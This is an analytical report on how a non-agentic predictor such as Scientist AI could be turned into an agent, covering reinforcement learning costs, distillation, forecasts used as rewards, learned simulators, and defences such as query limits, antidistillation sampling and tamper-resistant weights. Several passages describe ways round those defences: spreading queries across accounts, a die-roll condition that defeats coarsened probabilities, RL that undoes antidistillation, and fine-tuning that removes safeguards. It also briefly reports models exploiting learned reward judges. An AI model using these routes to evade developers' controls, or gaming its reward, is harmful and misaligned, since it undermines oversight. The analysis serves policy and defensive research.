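Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that open coding projects also usually start from a model that already follows instructions, because RL on a base model is unstable and less effective for coding. One model they tested, CodeR1-Zero, began as an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion weights and went through 832 steps of RL on 12,000 programming problems.

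The holder of a base model could do the instruction tuning first, which would add a stage to the conversion but not prevent it. But the resources needed to turn a base model into a capable software or web agent are much less certain than those needed to turn it into one that solves mathematics problems well.

### What reinforcement learning adds

RL may have raised R1-Zero's score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent by teaching the model to solve problems that were previously beyond it, or by making it reliably solve problems it already solved occasionally. Conversion should take more resources if RL has to teach new skills than if it only has to make existing ones reliable.

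Researchers try to separate the two by letting the base model attempt each problem many times. They measure pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem looks incapable on a single attempt, but over 256 attempts its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99 per cent.

Yue and colleagues used this measure to compare models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better when models had one attempt at each problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems at 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. Lucky guesses could explain this, so the researchers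 read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level exercises. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They conclude that RL made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller test that supports the same conclusion. The test used 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29.

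*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) supports this interpretation for RL but not for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers identified recurring kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result or going back to try something else. For each kind they found a vector, a list of numbers that makes the base model take such a step when added to its internal activity. They then ran the base model, using the trained model to determine when to add which vector. For models trained with RL, this closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and the trained one, even though vectors were added at only 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. For models fine-tuned on a teacher's written reasoning, it closed 11 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has,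 whereas fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning adds new ones. The method doesn't let a developer convert a predictive model without training, because it needs a trained model to determine when to add each vector. The vectors also come from the trained model's outputs, so some of the 76 per cent may reflect what training added.

*Select and Improve* (2026), a more controlled experiment, taught models to reason forwards from the start of a problem, backwards from its end, or both, and then applied RL. Models taught a single strategy could use it on longer problems, but their accuracy levelled off at about 50 or 60 per cent. The model taught both strategies did better because RL trained it to choose which one to use, and it did not develop a third.

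Other researchers report that RL can add new abilities. ProRL, a 2025 experiment, found that prolonged RL gave a model abilities it had lacked at the start. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites work in which models produced solutions after RL that were absent from the base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also finds a modest but real gain in reasoning when training runs long enough.

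Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, attribute the limits of ordinary RL to problems that a model never solves, because it learns nothing from them. They let a model attempt each problem up to 256 times and picked 10 that it rarely solved and 10 just beyond its reach. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to those 20, then applied RL, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five starting models, some of which already followed instructions, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RL. The gain came from RL combined with a few dozen worked solutions, so it doesn't show that RL alone can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

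These results conflict less than they seem. A language model assigns almost any text some tiny probability, so calling a solution "absent" from the base model means that it did not appear within a certain number of attempts. Short training runs appear mostly to make existing abilities reliable, while longer runs or a little teaching can add to them.

Both views imply that the first stage of conversion takes little compute. If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, an inspector can estimate in advance what a converter would get. The inspector could connect the predictor to a set of tasks, let it attempt each one several hundred times, and assume that a modest RL run could make it reliable at every task it completes at least once. If long runs add new abilities, this test would miss some of them, but the converter would need a long run to get them.

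### Why the best agents cost more

A long run can be expensive. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with the amount of RL. Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with only 8 billion weights, and had 3.5 times as many steps as ProRL. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

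R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the computation used for RL, R(C) is the share of answers that are correct after that much training, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, reaching 90 per cent of the gain takes nine times C_mid. A converter who will accept a mediocre agent can therefore stop early and save most of the money.

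The ceiling, A, depends on the training method. In one comparison, storing the numbers in the model's final layer more precisely raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, and training became unstable under some combinations of settings after about 4,000 GPU-hours. An unskilled converter could therefore use a lot of compute and still end up with a poor agent, though Khatri and colleagues have published a recipe that worked. They also found that larger models reach higher ceilings, so a powerful exempted predictor is an especially good starting point.

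The leading laboratories now use far more compute for RL than DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues report a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3, and a similar jump between two generations of xAI's Grok. If a laboratory started from DeepSeek's proportion, just under 4 per cent, and increased its RL compute tenfold, RL would use more than a third as much compute as the predictive training. A converter who wanted to match the best agents would therefore need a large run, which would be harder to hide than one of seven GPU-hours. These figures do not show that every conversion needs so much compute, since the laboratories are competing to build the best agent they can.

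RL also needs a reward that training cannot exploit. DeepSeek used a program to check answers in mathematics and programming, but it had to train another model to score qualities such as helpfulness. With that kind of reward, earlier versions of R1 could earn higher scores while doing worse in programming contests, so DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last few hundred steps. A converter can train an agent directly on a goal that is easy to check, such as breaking into a test computer. Running a company or winning an election has no such check, so a converter with one of those goals would have to rely on imitation, a simulation or an unreliable judge.

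### The arithmetic for a large predictor

To roughly compare the compute needed for predictive training and RL, suppose a larger predictor has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Predictive training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, with 2 used to compute the prediction and 4 to work out how to adjust the weights. RL takes about 8, because the model also has to generate each token before training on it, which adds 2.

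| Training | Calculation | FLOP | Share of the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive training on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 7×10¹⁰ × 1.5×10¹³ | 6.3×10²⁴ | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 6 × 7×10¹⁰ × 10⁸ | 4.2×10¹⁹ | 1/150,000 |
| RL on 10 billion generated tokens | 8 × 7×10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ | 5.6×10²¹ | about 1/1,100 |

On a chip that sustains 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the original training would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours, the fine-tuning 29 and the RL 3,900. Training an adapter takes about 67 per cent of the computation of full retraining, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the adapter experiments. It takes less because it skips the adjustments to the original weights, which account for about 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With an adapter, the RL run would take about 4.2×10²¹ FLOP, or 1/1,500 of the original training.

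DeepSeek's experience suggests that counting FLOP understates the cost of RL. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 8,000 tokens, which is a guess, the model generated about 43 billion tokens in training. It uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, so by the same rules the RL took about 1.3×10²² FLOP and the predictive training 3.3×10²⁴. That makes the RL 0.4 per cent of the original run in FLOP, but it was nearly 4 per cent in GPU-hours. Much of the difference probably arises because a model writes tokens one at a time, which leaves the chips partly idle, whereas in predictive training it can process a whole passage at once. If the same tenfold correction applied to the predictor with 70 billion weights, the RL would take 39,000 GPU-hours and cost about $78,000 at $2 an hour. A legal threshold set in FLOP would count only the uncorrected amount.

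The share also falls as the original training run gets larger. If a developer trained the same predictor on ten times as much data, the original run would use ten times as much compute, but the fine-tuning and RL in the table would use the same amount.

### What the base models had already read

All these base models were trained on a great deal of text by people pursuing goals, and some were also trained on the output of other AI systems. DeepSeek acknowledges that its web training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also says that the large amount of mathematics and code in the data exposed the base model to a lot of written reasoning, which helped it produce plausible solutions for RL to select. Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for its main RL experiments because the data behind the Qwen models were known to improve their mathematics, which made it harder to tell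 what RL had added. Many of the other experiments used Qwen models, so their results may make conversion look easier than it would be from a predictor with different training data.

Scientist AI should differ most on this point, because LawZero sorts the data in a way that is meant to keep the model from imitating the people whose writing it reads. The Predictor might learn what an engineer would probably type without tending to type it itself. If so, a newly attached output layer would rarely produce a useful action by chance. When an action succeeds once in 100 attempts, about one in seven groups of 16 attempts contains a success that RL can reinforce. When it succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one group in 60,000 does, and RL alone would be too slow to be practical.

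A converter would then have to start with examples. The results of Muennighoff and of Cai suggest that a language model needs very few, but those models already wrote fluent solutions and only had to write better ones. The Predictor, which returns only probabilities, might need far more than a thousand. But it would already have learned from its data what people do and what tends to follow, and the converter could draw on that knowledge.

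Researchers could run a small experiment to test how much LawZero's data labels matter. They could train two models of the same size on the same documents, one with the labels and one in the ordinary way, and then measure how much RL each needs to reach the same score on the same tasks. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

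## Experiments that train agents from a predictor's outputs

Retraining a predictor requires its weights, but someone who can only query it can still use its answers to train a separate model. The new model can learn to copy those answers. The predictor's estimates of how likely the new model's actions are to succeed can also serve as the reward. If the predictor is used to simulate what would happen after each action, the new model can practise without affecting the real world.

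### From forecasts to a policy

Suppose an online order has failed and a converter wants an agent that can complete it. The options are to reload the page, re-enter the address or switch to another card. The converter queries the predictor for the probability that the order will go through if someone takes each action, and gets 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The converter then labels the description of the situation with the action that has the highest probability, "switch to another card". Repeating this for 100,000 situations takes 300,000 queries and yields 100,000 labelled examples. Supervised fine-tuning on them produces a policy, a model that takes in a situation and returns an action.

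Once trained, the policy no longer needs the predictor. *World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict their surroundings, describes training on imagined outcomes as a way to do the computation for planning in advance, because the finished agent can act quickly without searching through possible futures. If the forecasts are right, the labelled action in the example succeeds 70 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a random choice.

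The computation is small. If each question takes 500 tokens, the 70-billion-weight predictor from the previous section's arithmetic would need about 15 GPU-hours to produce all 300,000 answers. Training a 7-billion-weight student on the examples would take less than two GPU-hours. Collecting 100,000 realistic situations could easily cost more than all of this computing.

The method works because an exempted predictor has the knowledge of the world needed to forecast where each action leads. The planner also needs a list of possible actions, which a small language model can generate, and a goal, which can be stated in one sentence.

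The forecast must also predict what would happen if someone took an action, regardless of what usually leads people to take it. Patients who take a strong drug may die more often than others because doctors give it to the sickest, so a model that relied only on this correlation would advise against a drug that helps. Bengio and colleagues design their Predictor to answer questions about the effects of actions, called interventional queries. The guardrail uses these forecasts to estimate how much harm an answer would cause, and blocks answers whose estimate is above a threshold. A planner can use the same kind of query to estimate how likely each action is to achieve a goal, then choose the action with the highest probability.

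Long tasks are harder than the example because the chance of success after one action depends on who makes the later decisions. The converter could ask the predictor for the chance of success if a competent person takes over after that action. If the forecasts are accurate, a policy trained on them should do at least as well as that person. The converter could then repeat the process with the new policy in the person's place, but the predictor would have to forecast the behaviour of a model that isn't in its data.

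### Distilling a reasoning model

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models, which are the best-known students. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites DeepSeek's work as evidence that distilled models can match and sometimes surpass their teachers at a fraction of the cost. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) used one of these students, with 7 billion weights, as the teacher of a Llama model with 3 billion. Distillation can also work with a modest number of examples. In a project called O1 Journey, a base model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of worked solutions outperformed o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

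These results are weak evidence about exempted predictors. R1 was already an agent in the narrow sense, so a student that imitates it copies behaviour that R1's developer had already produced with RL. The experiments show that such behaviour transfers through text alone, but they don't show that a student can learn it from a teacher that never had it.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared distillation with RL on the same mathematics questions. The teacher models had also been trained with RL. In almost all cases, RL alone produced a more accurate model than distillation alone, and distillation followed by RL did best. Distillation mainly increased the number of problems a student could solve given many attempts, which gave the later RL more successes to reinforce. A converter whose student almost never succeeds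 by chance could therefore use a predictor's answers to get RL started. The researchers tested the combination only on models with up to 3 billion weights.

### A forecaster as judge

A more relevant experiment uses a model's forecasts as the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how other language models learn. Testing each proposal requires a training run. Lin and colleagues estimate that an RL run with 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals per situation would need 25,600 of these tests. At 45 GPU-hours each, the tests would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

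Forecasts replaced most of the tests. A frozen language model read records of earlier experiments and predicted how much each proposal would improve the target model. The reward was this predicted improvement, scaled to make tasks comparable and capped to keep a few extreme forecasts from dominating. It was also adjusted for repeated or unusable proposals.

The trained model was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Lin and colleagues then tested its proposals with real training runs on tasks it had not seen. On ordinary language models, its proposals reduced the error by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Proposals from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, a much stronger general model, reduced it by 6.5 thousandths, and Qwen's own proposals before training had increased it by 7.9 thousandths. Fine-tuning Qwen directly on 300 real records made its proposals even worse than before training, so the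 forecasts contributed something that a small set of examples did not.

The judge was probably not a pure predictor, since a language model that can follow such a request has almost certainly had some training beyond prediction. But its contribution to the reward was a forecast, and the other model made all the proposals, so the experiment matches Scientist AI more closely than distillation from R1 does.

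It also exposed a weakness in this approach, because RL favours whatever the judge rates highly, including proposals that the judge overrates. When the judge used the same records throughout, its rankings eventually became worse than random. Lin and colleagues prevented this by periodically running the highest-rated proposals for real and adding the results to the records. Someone using a predictor as a judge would probably also need some real feedback, or a predictor that makes fewer such errors.

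Scientist AI is meant to make fewer errors. Bengio and colleagues argue that, given enough computation, the Predictor will very rarely assign a claim high probability when the posterior does not. This would make it a better judge, so the honesty for which a regulator exempts a predictor would also make it more useful to someone converting it into an agent. However, RL tends to find rare errors that raise the reward, so errors too rare to trouble ordinary users could still affect the agent's training. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

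### Practice in a predicted world

The evidence for simulators comes from models much closer to pure predictors. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. The researchers first trained a model with 2 billion weights on 2,541 hours of recorded human play to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They then added outputs for actions and rewards, trained these on the recordings, and applied RL to sequences of play that the model had generated.

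In 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of games and obtained a diamond in seven (0.7 per cent). A policy built on Google's Gemma 3 model and trained only to imitate the players made the pickaxe in 11 per cent. Dreamer 4 still plays poorly, since experienced players find a diamond in about 20 minutes. But obtaining a diamond takes more than 20,000 actions, and according to Hafner and colleagues, no earlier agent had done it by learning only from recordings.

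Before Hafner and colleagues added the action outputs, the video model was not an agent. It predicted what would happen after someone else's actions and had no reward. Dreamer 4 therefore shows that a predictor can be turned into an agent, which distillation from R1 does not. But it is not purely a case of training from a predictor's outputs, because the policy is built on the video model's own network, which Hafner and colleagues fine-tuned before the RL stage. Someone without the weights could not have used the same method.

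Hafner and colleagues also tested how many recorded actions the predictor needs. They gave the video model the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. On one measure of how accurately it predicts the effects of actions, it achieved 85 per cent of the improvement gained from using all the recorded actions, and on another it achieved all of it. A model trained mostly on video without recorded actions may therefore need few examples of actions before it can serve as a simulator. This weakens the hope that a predictor trained without acting would be of little use for training an agent.

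In DreamGym, the simulator and the agent are separate models. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict, in text, what an agent would see after each action and whether it had completed its task. They then trained other models as agents, using the simulator's predictions as the environment. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of agents built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained with the RL method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

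| Test | 80,000 real steps | Simulated steps only | Simulation, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 |
| ALFWorld (tasks in a virtual home) | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 |
| WebArena (realistic websites) | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 |

Practice in the simulator was nearly as good as real practice on the first two tests and better on WebArena, where it is hard to run many attempts and reset the website after each one. The agents were still weak on WebArena. Chen and colleagues mention success rates above 30 per cent, but their results for agents trained only in simulation range from 9.1 to 14.5 per cent across the models and RL methods they tried.

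DreamGym's agent practised only on simulated steps, but the simulator had learned from recordings of real attempts, including attempts by other agents on WebArena. It needed fairly few recorded steps, since 10,000 were enough to train WebShop agents to a success rate above 50 per cent. The simulator also started as a chatbot, not a base model, and wrote new practice tasks for the agent. But it was fine-tuned with a prediction loss and never acted on the websites itself. Of these experiments, DreamGym is the clearest test of whether an agent can learn from another model's forecasts without sharing its weights.

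Later simulators are much larger. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team used more than 10 million recorded interactions to train simulators of seven settings, including command lines, websites and Android phones. The larger simulator has 397 billion weights. Based on its own experiments, the team claims that training agents in simulation produced gains beyond those from real environments alone, partly because a simulator can create difficulties on request, such as a search that returns only part of an answer.

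The last stage of the simulator's training used RL to reward accurate simulation, so a rule that banned all RL would cover this simulator. A rule that banned only rewards based on the predictions' effects in the world might exempt it, because a reward for accuracy need not depend on those effects.

Experiments with robots show a similar pattern, with a larger gap between simulated and real practice. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) reports that robot policies trained in each of seven learned simulators did better than policies trained only by imitation, but worse than policies trained in the original, hand-built simulator. On a real robot that had to lift a bottle, policies from two of the learned simulators made 25 and 30 per cent of the possible progress, compared with 10 per cent for imitation.

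Simulators share the weakness of Lin's judge. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that errors accumulate over a long simulated sequence, and that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) gives the example of driving models that simulate driving on a pavement poorly because the recordings rarely contain it. In that paper's system, a predictive model first labels actions for a navigation policy, much as in the order example, and then simulates the environment in which the policy trains.

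A finished Scientist AI would be slower as a simulator than any of these, because another model would have to propose next states for its Predictor to score.

### Limits on questions and answers

A developer who keeps the weights private can restrict what users ask and what they get back. The experiments above didn't measure how much these restrictions would hinder honest users of a predictor, but the order example gives some idea.

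With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, asking all 300,000 questions would take 300 days from one account but ten days from 30 accounts. Javaheri and colleagues note that distillers reportedly use many accounts in different places. The same limit would also hinder honest users, such as a chemist who needs 300,000 answers to rank 100,000 compounds on three properties and has less reason to open 30 accounts.

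Coarser probabilities offer little protection when the converter needs only the order of the actions. Rounding to the nearest tenth changes nothing in the example. If the predictor reported only whether each probability exceeds one half, the answers would be no, no and yes, and the label would still be correct. If two actions got a yes, the converter could add the condition "and a fair die shows five or less", which multiplies each probability by 5/6 and so raises the effective threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. Coarser probabilities would also be useless to an engineer who needs to know whether a part fails once in a hundred times or once in a million.

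Savani and colleagues mention that companies selling access to language models can respond to distillation by withholding the probabilities of individual tokens, but a student model can still be trained on the text. Scientist AI's whole answer is a probability, so withholding it means refusing to answer the question.

Refusals can depend on a question's subject. Fornasiere and colleagues propose a ban on questions about how agents behave. It probably wouldn't cover the order example, because a question about whether an order goes through after a change of card doesn't mention an agent. A broader rule against questions about the effects of human actions would cover it, but would also cover most questions in medicine and engineering.

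Refusing questions on one dangerous subject is more practical. Javaheri and colleagues consider the trade-off sensible for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines questions on that subject and has reportedly frustrated one attempt to copy it. But such refusals also affect security professionals with legitimate questions, and someone converting a predictor could still train an agent for other work.

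### Output changes meant to spoil distillation

Antidistillation methods leave the answer available but try to make it harmful to train on. In the version that Savani and colleagues introduced, the teacher gives each possible next token the score

log p(token)/τ + λ · Δ(token)

and picks tokens with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Here p is the teacher's ordinary probability, τ is the temperature (a setting that makes the choice more or less random), Δ estimates how much training on the token would damage a student, and λ sets how much that damage counts. With λ at zero, the teacher writes normally.

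The developer doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it estimates Δ with a small stand-in model. It copies the stand-in and shifts the copy's weights slightly in the direction that worsens performance on a task such as mathematics. The harmful tokens are those to which the copy assigns a higher probability than the original does, because training on them worsens a student's performance in the same way.

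Savani and colleagues tested this on mathematics with a stand-in from a different model family than the student. The teacher could still answer about 70 per cent of the questions correctly while training on its solutions made the student worse. Raising the teacher's temperature alone did the same damage only when its accuracy fell to 20 per cent.

Accuracy understates the harm to users. In one example, from a setting with about 71 per cent accuracy, the teacher's reply to a question about a painter's sales begins with the word "fiber" repeated several times and a claim that it can't help with painting charges, then solves the problem correctly. *Hiding in Plain Sight* lists ungrammatical text, nonsense words and endless repetition among the side effects. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) adds that reasoning may switch to another language halfway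 through an English question, and recommends testing whether people can read the reasoning as well as whether the answer is right. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* proposes rewriting the reasoning after the teacher has finished, which doesn't change the teacher's accuracy, and reports that this worked against students with up to 32 billion weights.

A determined converter would follow distillation with RL, however. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. All three harmed the student at first. After RL, students trained on the two milder versions did almost as well as one trained on normal answers, and better than one that had RL without any distillation. Only the strongest setting caused lasting damage, and it also made the teacher useless. The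 student had just half a billion weights and was trained only on mathematics, so larger models might behave differently. But performance after RL is the relevant measure for a converter, who needs RL or something like it anyway to produce a good agent.

These methods also depend on having many ways to write the same answer. A predictor that returns a single number doesn't have them, so the developer can spoil the number only by making it wrong. Suppose the developer adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every probability in the order example. Switching cards would still rank first about three-quarters of the time, and a student trained on many similar cases would learn to prefer it. But a doctor asking about a 5 per cent risk might be told 25 per cent. The error would destroy the calibration that justified the exemption long before it was large enough to stop the converter.

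### Scientific use and known users

The main objection to all these limits is that a predictor has to answer many questions about interventions to be useful to science. A chemist who asks which of three catalysts is most likely to raise a yield is asking the same kind of question as the converter with the failed order, and both want the option with the highest probability. Javaheri and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics, where leaving steps out of a proof hinders an honest researcher as much as someone collecting training data. These users differ in what they do with the answers, which a filter can't detect by reading one question at a time.

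One response is to limit access to known users. A laboratory or hospital could register its staff and projects, receive a quota suited to the work, and agree to let the developer log its queries. The developer could then examine those queries together. A single question about a failed order is not suspicious, but 300,000 from an account registered for catalyst research would be. Javaheri and colleagues also favour examining related queries together, although they believe that existing systems mostly detect distillation only after it has happened.

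Registering users seems more promising than degrading the answers, because honest users would still get accurate numbers. However, they would lose some privacy, and those who don't belong to a recognised institution would face delays. Registration would also fail when a registered user's honest project requires the same questions as training an agent. For example, a robotics group that asks which grip is most likely to hold a cup is already collecting labels for a policy.

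None of these measures restrains the laboratory that owns the predictor, which can query its own model without limits, registration or spoiled outputs. Only a rule that covers the student would restrain the owner, and enforcing it would require a way to trace the student back to the predictor.

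## Tests of weights built to resist retraining

Turning a language model into an agent takes only a small fraction of the computation used to train it. If developers could build weights that resist retraining, a predictor could be published or stolen without giving others most of what they need to build an agent.

Researchers have been trying to build such weights for a different purpose, to stop published models from helping people make weapons or do other harm. One method trains the finished model against simulated fine-tuning, so that real fine-tuning later fails. The other leaves the unwanted knowledge out of the training data, so that the model has nothing to recover.

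### Training against simulated fine-tuning

In 2024, most safeguards on open models broke down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR that was meant to last for hundreds. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats a loop 750 times. In each round the developer fine-tunes copies of the model on the forbidden subject for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how much they have recovered. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less. The quantity to minimise is

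λ₁ · E[L_resist(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after simulated fine-tuning. L_resist is low when the attacked copy still fails on the forbidden subject, and E averages it over the simulated attacks. L_retain is low when the protected model still performs well on everything else. The two λs set the balance between these aims.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of L_resist mattered a great deal. When they maximised the attacker's error, the model learned to make that error very large for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Maximising the attacked copy's uncertainty about the next token held the simulated attacker back for the whole run.

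TAR was applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot with 8 billion weights, and tested with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25 per cent. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent, averaged over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | Unprotected | Protected | Protected, then attacked | Other subjects, before and after protection |
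|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR was a large improvement on RMU, an older method, with which biosecurity accuracy rose back to 64.9 per cent under the same attacks. But TAR lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary chatbot.

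Methods of this kind did worse in later tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred retraining steps or fewer. Some protected models regained the withheld knowledge without being taught it again, which means the safeguard had only hidden knowledge that was still in the weights.

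### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried the second method. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two keywords from a list. It removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a short final stage.

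O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was given to them, and they answered well when a question came with a passage containing the answer.

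Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the original training data, and each attack took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the text to be harder to obtain than the compute, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. This would hardly be an obstacle for someone converting a predictor, because recordings of people operating computers exist in bulk and RL needs only tasks that a program can check.

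Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that removing individual tokens from the training data suppressed a capability more than removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

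*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. The researchers removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20 per cent of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At about a billion weights, the model with document filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and the model with both methods needed 2.09 million. The advantage from adding suppression grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to 20 in the largest, and general ability suffered little.

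Every protected model eventually caught up, though. At the chip speed assumed earlier for the large predictor, fine-tuning a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes about half a minute. That token count is far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style and vocabulary, whereas answering the WMDP questions requires particular facts. It is unclear which measure suits agency better, since an agent needs both a format for its actions and the ability to choose good ones.

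### TamperBench

Developers of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put many models and defences through the same tests in *TAMPERBENCH*. They applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, including five protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The modifications included fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data (which can damage a safeguard by accident), and altering a model's internal activity while it runs. For each model and modification, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that left general ability largely intact. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests.

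No defence withstood every modification, and each model scored above 0.74 after at least one. Among the five protected models, the published TAR version did best, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, to each of three models, two of which were chatbots. Four of the defences left the chatbots' average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others destroyed most of the Llama models' ability and still failed to prevent harmful answers. TAR helped slightly on one model and not on the other two. Against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 steps with 2 per cent harmful data, one carefully tuned defence cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore stop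 accidental or half-hearted retraining, but someone who wants an agent has no reason to stop after 64 steps.

TamperBench tested whether models keep refusing, and it did not test filtered models, so its results do not count against *Deep Ignorance*. They do give reason to doubt developers' own figures. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers measured several hundred for the best defences. R1-Zero, by comparison, was trained for 10,400 steps.

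*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) claims that defences that slow down later training have fundamental limits, and recommends research on cryptographic methods and on changes to the model's architecture instead.

### Why agency gives a filter no clear target

Hazardous virology makes up a small, recognisable part of the training data, and a model can be useful without it. But a predictor needs most of the same abilities as an agent. To forecast whether a factory will open on time, a model has to follow a plan with many steps and work out what happens when one of them is delayed. To forecast a negotiation, it has to understand what people want and how they will try to get it. A developer who removed these abilities would make the model harder to convert mainly by making it bad at predicting.

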